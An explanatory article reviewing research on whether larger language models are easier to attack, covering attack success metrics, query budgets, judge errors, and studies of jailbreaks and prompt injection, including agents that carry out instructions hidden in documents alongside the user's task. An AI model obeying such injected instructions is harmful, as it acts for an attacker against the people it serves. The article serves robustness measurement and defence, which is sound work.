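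Three cues are too few to rule out a modest effect, and most of them changed the form of an answer more than its correctness. The results for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models are also mixed. When the automated search looked for cases where a model wrongly contradicts the user, 52% of the results were real failures for Haiku, the smallest of the three models, compared with 39% for Sonnet and 9% for Opus. When it looked for unnecessary code, the figures were 28% for Haiku, 15% for Sonnet and 32% for Opus. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and their training may differ in other ways.

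Leading models also still take shortcuts of another kind. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that models can reach correct answers to hard science problems by shortcuts instead of proper reasoning, and that measures to prevent this lowered their accuracy by varying amounts. High scores on difficult problems therefore do not prove that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

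## How attack success is measured and what distorts comparisons by size

Researchers can test Link C, that larger models are easier to attack, by attacking a small model and a large one and counting the successes. They count successes in different ways, and the choice can reverse the result. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in their training, and the same attack can take more compute on a larger model.

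### Two measures that can disagree

Suppose a test set has $N$ inputs. A model answers $C$ of them correctly, and an attack then makes it answer $F$ of those $C$ wrongly. The two standard measures are

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{F}{C}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{C-F}{N} = \frac{C}{N}\left(1-\frac{F}{C}\right).$$

Accuracy under attack is ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. A more accurate model can therefore lose a larger share of its correct answers and still have higher accuracy under attack.

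Suppose a small model and a large model are attacked on the same 1,000 inputs. The small model gets 800 right before the attack and 400 of those wrong after it, so the attack success rate is 50% and accuracy under attack is 40%. The large model gets 950 right before the attack and 494 of those wrong after it, so its attack success rate is 52% and its accuracy under attack is 45.6%. The large model is therefore easier to attack as measured by success rate, but harder as measured by accuracy under attack.

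The two measures can also rank real models in opposite orders. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa to detect political bias and averaged the results of two attacks. The large version had a higher attack success rate than the base version (35.5% versus 34.8%) but also a higher accuracy under attack (45.7% versus 44.3%). With a test set of 1,000 texts, both differences could be due to chance, so the example is weak evidence about how size affects RoBERTa's robustness.

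Papers also use "attack success rate" for different quantities. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines it as the fall in accuracy, $F/N$. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of adversarial examples. If the attacker alters every test input, including those the model already got wrong, this rate equals 100% minus accuracy under attack. The table applies all four definitions to the invented models above.

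| Measure | Small model | Large model | Easier to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, $F/C$ | 50.0% | 52.0% | Large |
| Accuracy under attack | 40.0% | 45.6% | Small |
| Fall in accuracy, $F/N$ | 40.0 points | 49.4 points | Large |
| Wrong answers among all altered inputs | 60.0% | 54.4% | Small |

Someone deploying a classifier may care most about accuracy under attack, but $F/C$ is the better measure for link C because it adjusts for how accurate the model was before the attack. For a similar reason, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked only inputs that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, a wrong answer could reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness.

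However, this rule gives each model a different set of inputs. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that attacking only correctly classified texts may introduce selection bias. Suppose the large model's 950 correct answers include the small model's 800 plus 150 harder inputs. The attack might succeed on 360 of the 800 and 134 of the 150, for the same total of 494. On the 800 inputs both models got right, the attack then succeeds less often against the large model (45%) than against the small one (50%). The large model's overall rate is higher only because it includes the 150 harder inputs, where the attack usually succeeded.

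Researchers can check for this by also reporting results on the inputs that every model got right. They can't use all the inputs the small model got right, because a larger model may get some of those wrong. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, found that BERT-Large did worse than the much smaller BERT-Mini on at least 4% of MNLI pairs, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

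### Attacks that change the correct answer

All of these measures assume that the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged, but attack programs often break this condition. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, collected 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers. One attack turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic" and counted the model's new answer, "positive", as a success. When five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts, only 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abuse texts kept their original label. (A sentiment text that people rated as neutral counted as having lost its label, so not all of the other 49% had reversed their meaning.)

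Gupta and colleagues examined this problem in their 2023 study of 19 fine-tuned models. They ran TextFooler and four other attacks that need no access to a model's parameters:

- PWWS also replaces important words with synonyms.
- BAE replaces or adds words that a BERT-like model suggests.
- DeepWordBug edits characters.
- TextBugger edits both characters and words.

They then compared the usual attack success rate with a stricter one,

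$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}[\text{model fooled}]\;\mathbb{1}[\text{true label kept}]\;\mathbb{1}[\text{detector fooled}],$$

where the sum runs over the $C$ texts the model first classified correctly and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The detector was a BERT-Base model that they had trained to tell ordinary texts from texts altered by TextFooler. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs and 0.8% of ordinary texts from AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic.

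Success rates fell sharply. TextFooler's success rate on MNLI against GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's rate fell the least on MNLI because its edits seldom change a text's meaning, but it still dropped by 51.5 points there and by 20.3 points on AG News.

Part of the fall came from edits that changed a text's true label. On MNLI, three of the five attacks did this to 40% of texts on average, and BAE did it even more often. On AG News the rates were 11% to 32%, probably because swapping a few words rarely turns a sports story into a business story. If the 40% average held for TextFooler against GPT2-XL, valid edits would still have fooled that model on 55% to 60% of the texts. In that case, the detector must account for most of the remaining fall to 6%.

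That makes 6% a poor estimate of how vulnerable GPT2-XL itself is. The detector had trained on TextFooler's own edits, and TextFooler stops once the model's answer changes, without trying to get past a detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for edits that fool both. (It did generalise to some extent, and caught 40% to 84% of the valid MNLI attacks from programs it had not trained on, apart from BAE.)

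The other numbers are also rough. Gupta and colleagues attacked only 100 examples per dataset, so a rate of 6% represents six texts at most, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. They used GPT-4 to check whether each altered text kept its label, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%, so some of the apparent label changes may be GPT-4's mistakes. One of the researchers checked a sample of TextFooler's MNLI edits by hand and found 35% of them too garbled or ambiguous to label. GPT-4's labels matched the researcher's on 80% of the rest.

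Label changes distort a comparison between sizes only if they are more common at one size than another. There is some reason to expect this, because an attack program keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes. If a larger model takes more edits to fool, more of the successful attacks on it will have changed the text's meaning. Suppose an attack appears to succeed on 60 of 100 texts at both sizes, but 10 of the successes against the small model and 25 of those against the large one changed the true label. The valid success rates are then 50% and 35%.

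### Attempts, queries and computation

Attacks succeed more often when they are allowed more queries to the model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) reports that the query limit considerably affected success rates, which were quite low when attackers had only a few queries. Attacks also differ greatly in how many queries they need. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), two older attacks took at least 20 and 50 times as many queries as the new one. When Asthana and colleagues capped every attack at 500 queries per text, an attack called IGA succeeded on 59% of SST-2's short film reviews and on none of IMDB's long ones, perhaps because it ran out of queries. Recent papers such as *RL-ATTACK* (2026) therefore report the average number of queries, the share of the text changed and the similarity in meaning alongside accuracy after the attack.

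The effect of repeated attempts is largest for chat models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose these numbers because of a 2023 study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method of getting chat models to comply with harmful requests, against 31% for a rival method. The study's own method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival's result came from a single output. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, sampling 50 answers to each with high randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

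When comparing models of different sizes, researchers also have to choose whether to measure the attack budget in steps or in computation. One attack step on a model with ten times the parameters takes roughly ten times the computation, so if every model gets the same computation, the larger ones face fewer steps. Howe and colleagues reported both measures, and also reported the computation used in an attack as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. The choice of measure affected the comparison for the Qwen2.5 family, because attacks needed similar numbers of steps at every size but more computation on larger models.

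A fixed attack budget can also hide differences between models. If an attack fools every model on 99% of inputs, or on almost none, its success rate can't show which is more robust. To avoid this, Howe and colleagues used ten steps of one attack on some tasks and only two on others. They also plotted success against budget for each model, which is a better solution because two models that look equal at 500 queries may differ at 50.

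### Judges that make uneven mistakes

In classification, a program can check whether the model's answer matches the label. When a chat model writes a free answer, someone or something has to judge whether the attack worked, and researchers usually give this job to another language model. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the measured rate will be

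$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues gave an example with two systems against which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of real successes ($t = 0.76$) and 16% of failures ($f = 0.16$) as successes for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second ($t = 0.90$, $f = 0.30$). A judge with the same overall accuracy on a small and a large model can therefore produce a size trend even when attacks succeed equally often on both.

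Judges do make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite two judges that often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. They also cite a finding that measured attack success depends on how many words the model is allowed to write. If models of different sizes write responses that differ in style or length, the same judge may make different errors on them, so researchers should check its errors at each size separately.

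### Differences between training runs

Fine-tuning involves randomness, such as the order of the training examples, so two runs with the same model and data can produce different classifiers. Zhong and colleagues measured this by pretraining ten models at each of five BERT sizes and fine-tuning each model five times. Two BERT-Base models that differed only in the fine-tuning run disagreed on about 8% of MNLI pairs, although their overall accuracies were nearly equal. The disagreement grew with size, from 7.2% for BERT-Mini to 8.6% for BERT-Large.

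Accuracy is stable because most of these differences cancel out, but attack success may be less stable. Biju and colleagues argued in 2022 that adversarial inputs depend on a network's exact parameters. If they are right, two runs with the same accuracy could differ noticeably in how easily an attack fools them. Researchers need several runs per size to find out. Howe and colleagues used at least three for their classifiers. Gupta and colleagues trained most of their models three times but the largest ones only once, so the variation between runs is hardest to estimate for the largest models, which affect a size trend most.

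### Differences between models sold as one family

Two models with the same family name may differ in much more than size. Howe and colleagues used Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because its developers trained every size in a consistent way on the same public data. Qwen2.5 is more capable, but its developers have not released its training data, and larger models generated much of that data. Its chat versions also had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect this explains why the larger ones resisted harmful requests better.

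Models that share a family name can differ in more than size, which can make comparisons between them misleading. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) tested unusual characters and similar tricks on three DeepSeek models. Attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time on the model with 7 billion parameters, 40.0% on the one with 8 billion and 78.5% on the one with 14 billion. Size can hardly explain why the middle model resisted attacks so much better than the other two, and the paper attributes the pattern to differences in training. Comparing only two of the models could suggest that size helps a great deal or hurts a great deal, depending on whether the 8-billion model is paired with the smaller or the larger one.

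The trend can also depend on the attack. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested how easily instructions hidden in documents could manipulate models that rank search results. With one kind of instruction, larger models were generally easier to manipulate in both the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 families. With another, attack success still rose with size in Gemma-3, but in Qwen3 it levelled off in places and sometimes fell. A result from one family and one attack is weak evidence about size in general.

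Some attacks also favour the model they were developed on. If researchers search for a trigger on a small model and reuse it on larger ones, a lower success rate on the larger models may only mean that the trigger transfers badly. A new search on each model is fairer, but it can still depend partly on a model of one size. For example, the BEAST attack normally draws candidate words from the model under attack. Howe and colleagues used it on classifiers, which don't generate text, so they drew the candidates from the smallest or nearly smallest model in each family instead. They still tested each candidate on the model under attack, so any bias is probably small. Drawing candidates from a larger model as well would be an easy way to check.

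### What would test the whole claim

Even a perfect measurement of link C would not show that spurious cues explain it. To show that, researchers would have to measure reliance on cues and attack success at several model sizes, then change the reliance at each size and see how attack success changes.

Reliance on spurious correlations has to be measured independently of the attack, because reliance inferred from how well triggers work can't explain why they work. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, offered a suitable measure that needs only ordinary test data. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. A model that relies on such words should be more accurate on test examples where the word comes with its usual label than on those where it doesn't. Serrano and colleagues shuffled which answers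 were correct to work out how often chance would produce a gap that large. For RoBERTa-Large on SNLI, the probability was below one in a thousand trillion. The gap may partly arise because examples without the usual label are harder, so it's most informative when comparing models on the same examples.

Planting a cue gives more control over how often it appears and how often it goes with the same label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) varied both, using actors' names in film reviews as cues. When 1% of the training reviews contained the cue, the model misclassified every review in which the name was associated with the wrong label. Unlike a typical backdoor trigger, a name that goes with positive reviews only 90% of the time also appears in some negative reviews, which a larger model can learn from.

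The attack success rates should come from one consistently trained model family, such as Pythia, with several fine-tuning runs per size and a check that the altered texts keep their labels. The researchers would need at least two kinds of attack, one that adds or removes the spurious cue and a general one such as TextFooler. Removing a cue from the training data will almost certainly weaken an attack that uses it. The result for the general attack matters more because the 2022 claim was about adversarial attacks in general.

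Finally, they would retrain every size on data without the cue. Let $V$ be the attack success rate. The part of the size gap that depends on the cue is

$$\big(V_{\text{large}}-V_{\text{small}}\big)_{\text{with cue}}-\big(V_{\text{large}}-V_{\text{small}}\big)_{\text{without cue}}.$$

Here are two invented outcomes, in per cent:

| Training data | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
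| With the cue | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the cue, outcome 1 | 45 | 47 | 2 |
| Without the cue, outcome 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

In outcome 1, removing the cue eliminates 8 of the gap's 10 points, so the cue explains most of the larger model's extra vulnerability. In outcome 2, removing the cue makes both models harder to attack, as link B predicts, but the gap stays the same, so it must have another cause. If the larger model was no easier to attack before the cue was removed, link C fails for that model family.

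Removing natural cues is hard. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples so that thousands of individual words predicted labels less strongly. Models trained on the reweighted data still relied on those words, though somewhat less. The reweighting also strengthened the link between some two-word phrases and the labels, so the models could learn much the same pattern in another form. Researchers would therefore have to measure reliance again after retraining, rather than assume that changing the data had eliminated it.

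Another option is to replace the data. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, 2022) had language models write new versions of SNLI and MNLI, and filtered out examples that contributed to spurious correlations. Anyone can train a model of any size on these datasets, but the datasets differ from the originals in more than their cues. Planting a cue avoids this problem, because the training sets with and without the cue can otherwise be identical.

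No published study seems to have combined all three parts, but several have covered some of them. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find spurious words automatically and reports that reducing models' use of them made the models more robust. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) describes a training method that penalises reliance on words closely tied to one label, and reports better results on adversarial data. Both support link B, but a full test would need to repeat such an experiment at several model sizes and compare the gaps.

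*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested how size affects reliance on spurious cues by planting cues in the training data of Llama models, and found no reliable benefit from size. On Yelp reviews with a planted writing style, for example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less accurate and less robust than the 7-billion version. Howe and colleagues compared attack success over a much wider range of sizes, but did not measure how much their models relied on spurious cues.

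The full experiment would be feasible. It would require 50 fine-tuned models, with five fine-tuning runs for each combination of five model sizes and two training sets. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 250 models for each of their three tasks.

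## Attack success across model sizes

Larger models are not generally easier to attack. When researchers fine-tune small and large models on the same task and attack both, the larger one is more often harder to fool, but the effect depends heavily on the task and sometimes reverses. The claim that larger models are easier to attack has more support for models that follow written instructions. Some attacks on these models work more often as the models become more capable, though spurious cues are not the most likely reason.

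### Adding tokens to a text

Howe and colleagues ran the broadest test of link C on fine-tuned models. They turned ten Pythia models into classifiers by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a label. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned every model on 20,000 examples per task without training against attacks.

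Four of the six classification tasks were recognising spam emails (Spam), judging film reviews (IMDB), and picking the more helpful (Helpful) or the more harmless (Harmless) of two conversations with an assistant. Only the Pythia models did the other two, which used program-generated examples. In PasswordMatch, the model had to decide whether two strings were the same, and in WordLength, which of two words was longer. In the one generation task, StrongREJECT, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests that they should refuse.

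All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text. RandomToken tries up to 1,280 strings of ten random tokens. GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model's gradients to choose its ten tokens. In these experiments, it searched for a separate string for each text. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step. These attacks rarely change the correct answer. *Does robustness improve with scale?*, a short summary of the research, points out that a spam email with a handful of extra tokens is still spam.

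The effect of model size on GCG's success rate differed sharply between tasks. On IMDB, the median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, it was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 123.7 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and size had no obvious benefit on Helpful.

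Larger models were not always harder to attack on tasks where they were much more accurate. They were harder to attack on IMDB, where the lowest accuracy in any training run was 86.1% for the smallest Pythia model and 95.5% for the largest, presumably because they made better use of core features. Size helped less on Spam, where even the smallest model reached 98.0% and had little left to learn. But on WordLength, larger models were no harder to attack, even though accuracy rose from 87.6% to 96.0%, nearly as much as on IMDB.

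WordLength also fits the 2022 explanation poorly. Crowd workers did not write its examples, so it lacks the habits of phrasing that made "never" a cue for contradiction in MNLI. It may still contain cues, since a long first word is usually the longer of the two, and a model could partly rely on that. But the attack leaves both words unchanged and adds tokens after them, where ordinary examples have no text and the instructions say to ignore any that appears. Those tokens are therefore very unlikely to have predicted a label during fine-tuning, and cues in the dataset probably don't fully explain the attacks. This is inferred from how Howe and colleagues built the task, since they did not study its cues, and it does not rule out patterns that the models learned in pretraining. Perhaps some models treat the extra tokens as part of the second word.

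Attack success fell steadily with model size only on the generation task. Before the attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused 55.6% of the harmful requests and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98.1%. Attacks on the requests each model had refused succeeded less often on the larger models. These were the only models with safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it.

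### What a larger model costs to attack

Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attack budget at every model size. Attacks needed more steps to reach a given success rate on larger Pythia models, but not on larger Qwen2.5 models. In both families, larger models always took more computation to attack.

Larger models cost more to train as well, so a fairer comparison may be to count the attacker's computation as a share of what the developer spent on pretraining. Let $\kappa$ be that share and $\rho$ the attack success rate. Howe and colleagues fitted the line

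$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success. Ten times as much computation multiplies these odds by $10^a$. Suppose an attack works on 10% of texts, which is odds of 1 to 9. If $a = 1$, ten times the computation raises the success rate to 53%. If $a = 0.5$, it raises it to only 26%. A smaller slope $a$ means that the attacker gains less from extra effort.

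The slope was usually smaller for larger models. With GCG on Pythia, this was generally true even on Spam, where some larger models were easier to fool at the standard budget of ten steps. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, the slope under GCG had little relation to model size. Larger models of both families had larger slopes with BEAST on Spam and with random tokens on WordLength. So whether extra effort helps the attacker more against a small model or a large one can depend on the attack, even when the task and models are the same.

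### Replacing words

Unlike appending tokens, which leaves all the original words in place, word substitution can remove or disguise core features. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested word substitution on T5 and OPT models with about 100 million to more than 10 billion parameters, and on two sizes of Llama. Their attack uses the model's gradients to find an influential word, replaces it with the similar word that pushes the model furthest towards an error, and repeats.

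They fine-tuned the models on IMDB and SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (news stories), MRPC (sentence pairs, classified by whether they mean the same thing), and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries, classified by topic). The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Task | T5, 60M | T5, 11B | OPT, 125M | OPT, 13B | Llama, 7B | Llama, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
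| IMDB | 84.9 | 47.5 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| SST-2 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| MRPC | 95.9 | 92.0 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| AG News | 58.1 | 15.3 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| DBPedia | 59.5 | 11.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 | 23.3 | 26.6 |

(Two of the numbers for the largest T5 are doubtful. Yang and colleagues also give 66.0% for it on IMDB, but that row is identical to the one for a different model and looks like a copying error. On AG News, the accuracies they report imply a success rate of about 8%, not 15.3%. Either way, the largest T5 was harder to attack than the smallest on both tasks.)

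Attacks succeeded less often against the largest model in ten of the fifteen comparisons. Most of the five exceptions are small, and three come from Llama, whose two sizes differ by less than a factor of two. SST-2 is the only task where attacks succeeded more often against the largest model in all three families.

The results for the sizes in between are much less orderly. On SST-2, the success rate against T5 rose from 73.0% at 60 million parameters to 94.0% at 770 million, then fell. On MRPC, it fell from 95.9% to 77.7% over the same range, then rose. The success rate against OPT on SST-2 dropped to 10.4% at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 18.5% at 13 billion.

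Differences between model families were larger than most differences within them. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 64.4% of reviews against a T5 model with 3 billion parameters and on 16.8% against an OPT model with 2.7 billion. When Yang and colleagues gave OPT a separate classification layer instead of having it write the label as a word, small models became noticeably easier to attack and large ones only slightly. As model size increased, success on IMDB fell from 31.5% to 16.4% with the layer and from 23.0% to 15.0% without it.

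The attack also replaced more words in larger models' inputs. On IMDB, it replaced 9.3% of words for the smallest T5 and 13.3% for the largest, and the share rose from 3.7% to 6.7% for OPT. If the extra edits changed the meaning of more reviews, these success rates understate the benefit of size.

### Small and large versions of the same model

Developers often use transfer learning, fine-tuning a model on one task and then on a related task for which they have less data. Turbal and colleagues tested how this affects robustness. They fine-tuned models on 600 examples of hate speech, political bias or gender bias, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples from one of the other two tasks. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and a gradient-based word-substitution attack called A2T. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over the three tasks and both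 attacks.

| Model | Direct fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117M) | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-2 medium (345M) | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 large (762M) | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| BERT base (110M) | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT large (340M) | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa base (125M) | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa large (355M) | 40.6 | 44.7 |

Turbal and colleagues concluded that larger models are more resilient, meaning that transfer learning increased their vulnerability less than it did for smaller models. Attack success rose by about 6 points for BERT base and less than 2 for BERT large, and by about 8 points for RoBERTa base and 4 for RoBERTa large. There were exceptions on individual tasks, such as political bias, where transfer learning increased vulnerability more for RoBERTa large than for RoBERTa base.

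This result does not show that larger models resist attacks in general. After direct fine-tuning, the larger models had no consistent advantage, and BERT-large was easier to attack than BERT-base. Turbal and colleagues write that BERT's initial attack success rate fell with size, but the averages in their table rise. They mention shortcut learning as a possible reason why transfer learning makes models more vulnerable. They did not measure it, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether larger models resisted attacks better because they learned fewer shortcuts.

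Even within one study, the large version of a model can be easier to attack than the base version in some model families and harder in others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, fine-tuned classifiers to tell machine-written text from human writing, then paraphrased the machine-written texts to see whether the classifiers would still recognise them. Before any defence, the attack success rate rose from base to large for ALBERT (63.6% to 97.1%) and DeBERTa (23.0% to 51.7%), but fell for RoBERTa (81.9% to 30.2%). After one of the two kinds of defensive training tested, all three comparisons reversed, though ALBERT's only by about a point. The study reports a single figure for each model, so some of these gaps may also reflect differences between training runs.

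Some comparisons between models of different sizes don't isolate the effect of size. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports attack success rates of 93.75% for BERT-base (110 million parameters) and 0% for both RoBERTa-base (125 million) and Flan-T5 (250 million). The two larger models had the lower rates, but RoBERTa is only 14% larger than BERT, and the two faced different tests. The 93.75% for BERT comes from the TextFooler attack on film reviews, while the 0% for RoBERTa comes from BERTAttack on question answering.

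The samples are also very small. RoBERTa's 0% attack success rate comes from seven inputs, because it answered only seven of twenty correctly before the attack. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail on all seven about 8% of the time. BERT's accuracy before the attack was 48% on a two-label task, no better than guessing, so its answers may have been easy to change because it had barely learned the task.

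### Cheap and expensive attacks on chat models

Chat models usually receive safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies anyway. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation such attacks need. They tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack. One uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string, one has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and one puts the request into ready-made templates.

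| Attack | Success within 10 queries, 0.5B (%) | Success within 10 queries, 7B (%) | Computation to reach 50% success, 0.5B | Computation to reach 50% success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 99 | 73 | 20.0 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting | 99 | 97 | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Templates | 99 | 94 | 8.2 | 22.8 |

Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations per request. Going from the smallest model to the largest, the gradient search needed 20 times as much computation, but the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Part of the increase is because each step takes more computation on a larger model. The count also includes the model that judged the answers, whose size stayed the same throughout. The success rates within ten queries do not depend on the amount of computation, and they show a similar pattern. The larger model resisted the gradient search noticeably better, but it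 resisted the other two attacks hardly any better.

Templates succeeded more often than the gradient search against the 7-billion-parameter model and needed far less computation. The extra computation needed for the gradient search therefore does little to protect the model unless something else stops the templates. Attackers can also avoid some of the computation needed to attack a large model by developing the attack on a small one and reusing it. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model from a newer Qwen family, the attack succeeded against the larger model on 15% of requests.

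### Results on newer models

Research from 2026 on newer models and other tasks has not found a consistent trend either. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested Qwen3 models that turn texts into vectors for search engines. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters generally lost less search quality than one with 0.6 billion when the inputs contained small surface changes. The benefit of size was weaker and less reliable when the changes reordered or paraphrased the text. Larger models may be better at recognising misspelled words, which would explain this pattern without involving spurious cues.

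Reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, gave a different result. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million human or machine preferences between answers. Attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often on larger models, which supports link C. Against other attacks, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

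*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* argued in 2024 that larger models are more easily misled by wrong examples in a prompt. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on its own theory and tests on 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models could generally tolerate more corruption of the examples, with exceptions such as Cerebras-GPT, whose 590-million-parameter model tolerated more than its 1.3-billion-parameter model. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts tolerated almost none. Part of the disagreement may come from the 2024 experiments, which used larger models and scored answers as wrong even when they correctly followed examples with reversed labels.

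Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while doing another task. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It tested attacks hidden in official notices to pilots against seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Success rates ranged from 52.9% to 63.9%, with overlapping margins of error. The rate was 63.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 63.2% for a 70-billion one and 56.7% for the 120-billion one. The models came from several families and had different limits on answer length, so this is only rough evidence that size makes no difference.

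In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), prompt injection succeeded 47.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 42.5% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter one, which the researchers had compressed to fit on their hardware. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did the ordinary task equally well, but attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time, so model family again mattered more than a doubling of size.

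Attacks on safety training also showed no clear trend with model size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger ones tended to be harder to attack (a rank correlation of −0.64). With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, twice the rate for a Llama model with 3 billion.

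### Why larger models sometimes do worse

Where larger models are easier to attack, one explanation is that they follow instructions better. *Silent Egress* (2026) makes this argument about prompt injection. A model that followed instructions perfectly would also follow an attacker's, unless it could tell whose instructions to follow. The argument is plausible, but the paper did not test it, because its experiments used only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

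*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama chat models without special defences: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, which follows instructions best. Prompt injection succeeded most often against Llama 3.3 on every benchmark. The last two models are the same size, so the difference between them must come from training. This is some evidence for the instruction-following explanation over one based on size, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

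Results from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, show what this failure looks like in more capable models. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, compared with 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, the small version sold under the same name. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of its job and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it still completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. But the newer GPT-5.4 had a success rate of only 12.6%, so greater capability does not have to bring greater vulnerability. (OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models.)

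In this failure, the model treats text that looks like an instruction as if the user had written it. Calling that a shortcut too stretches the 2022 claim a long way, because Biju and colleagues were writing about classifiers, where the usual examples of spurious cues are accidents in a dataset. Developers deliberately train models to follow instructions, and the attacker abuses this by putting an instruction in the wrong place. Removing accidental patterns from the training data would not fix the problem, but teaching models which parts of their input to take instructions from might.

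Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model's gradients may identify the important words more precisely, which could explain why attack success against T5 sometimes rose with size. If so, the same improvement in language understanding makes the model more accurate and the attack more efficient. They did not test this, but a simple check is whether the rise disappears with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

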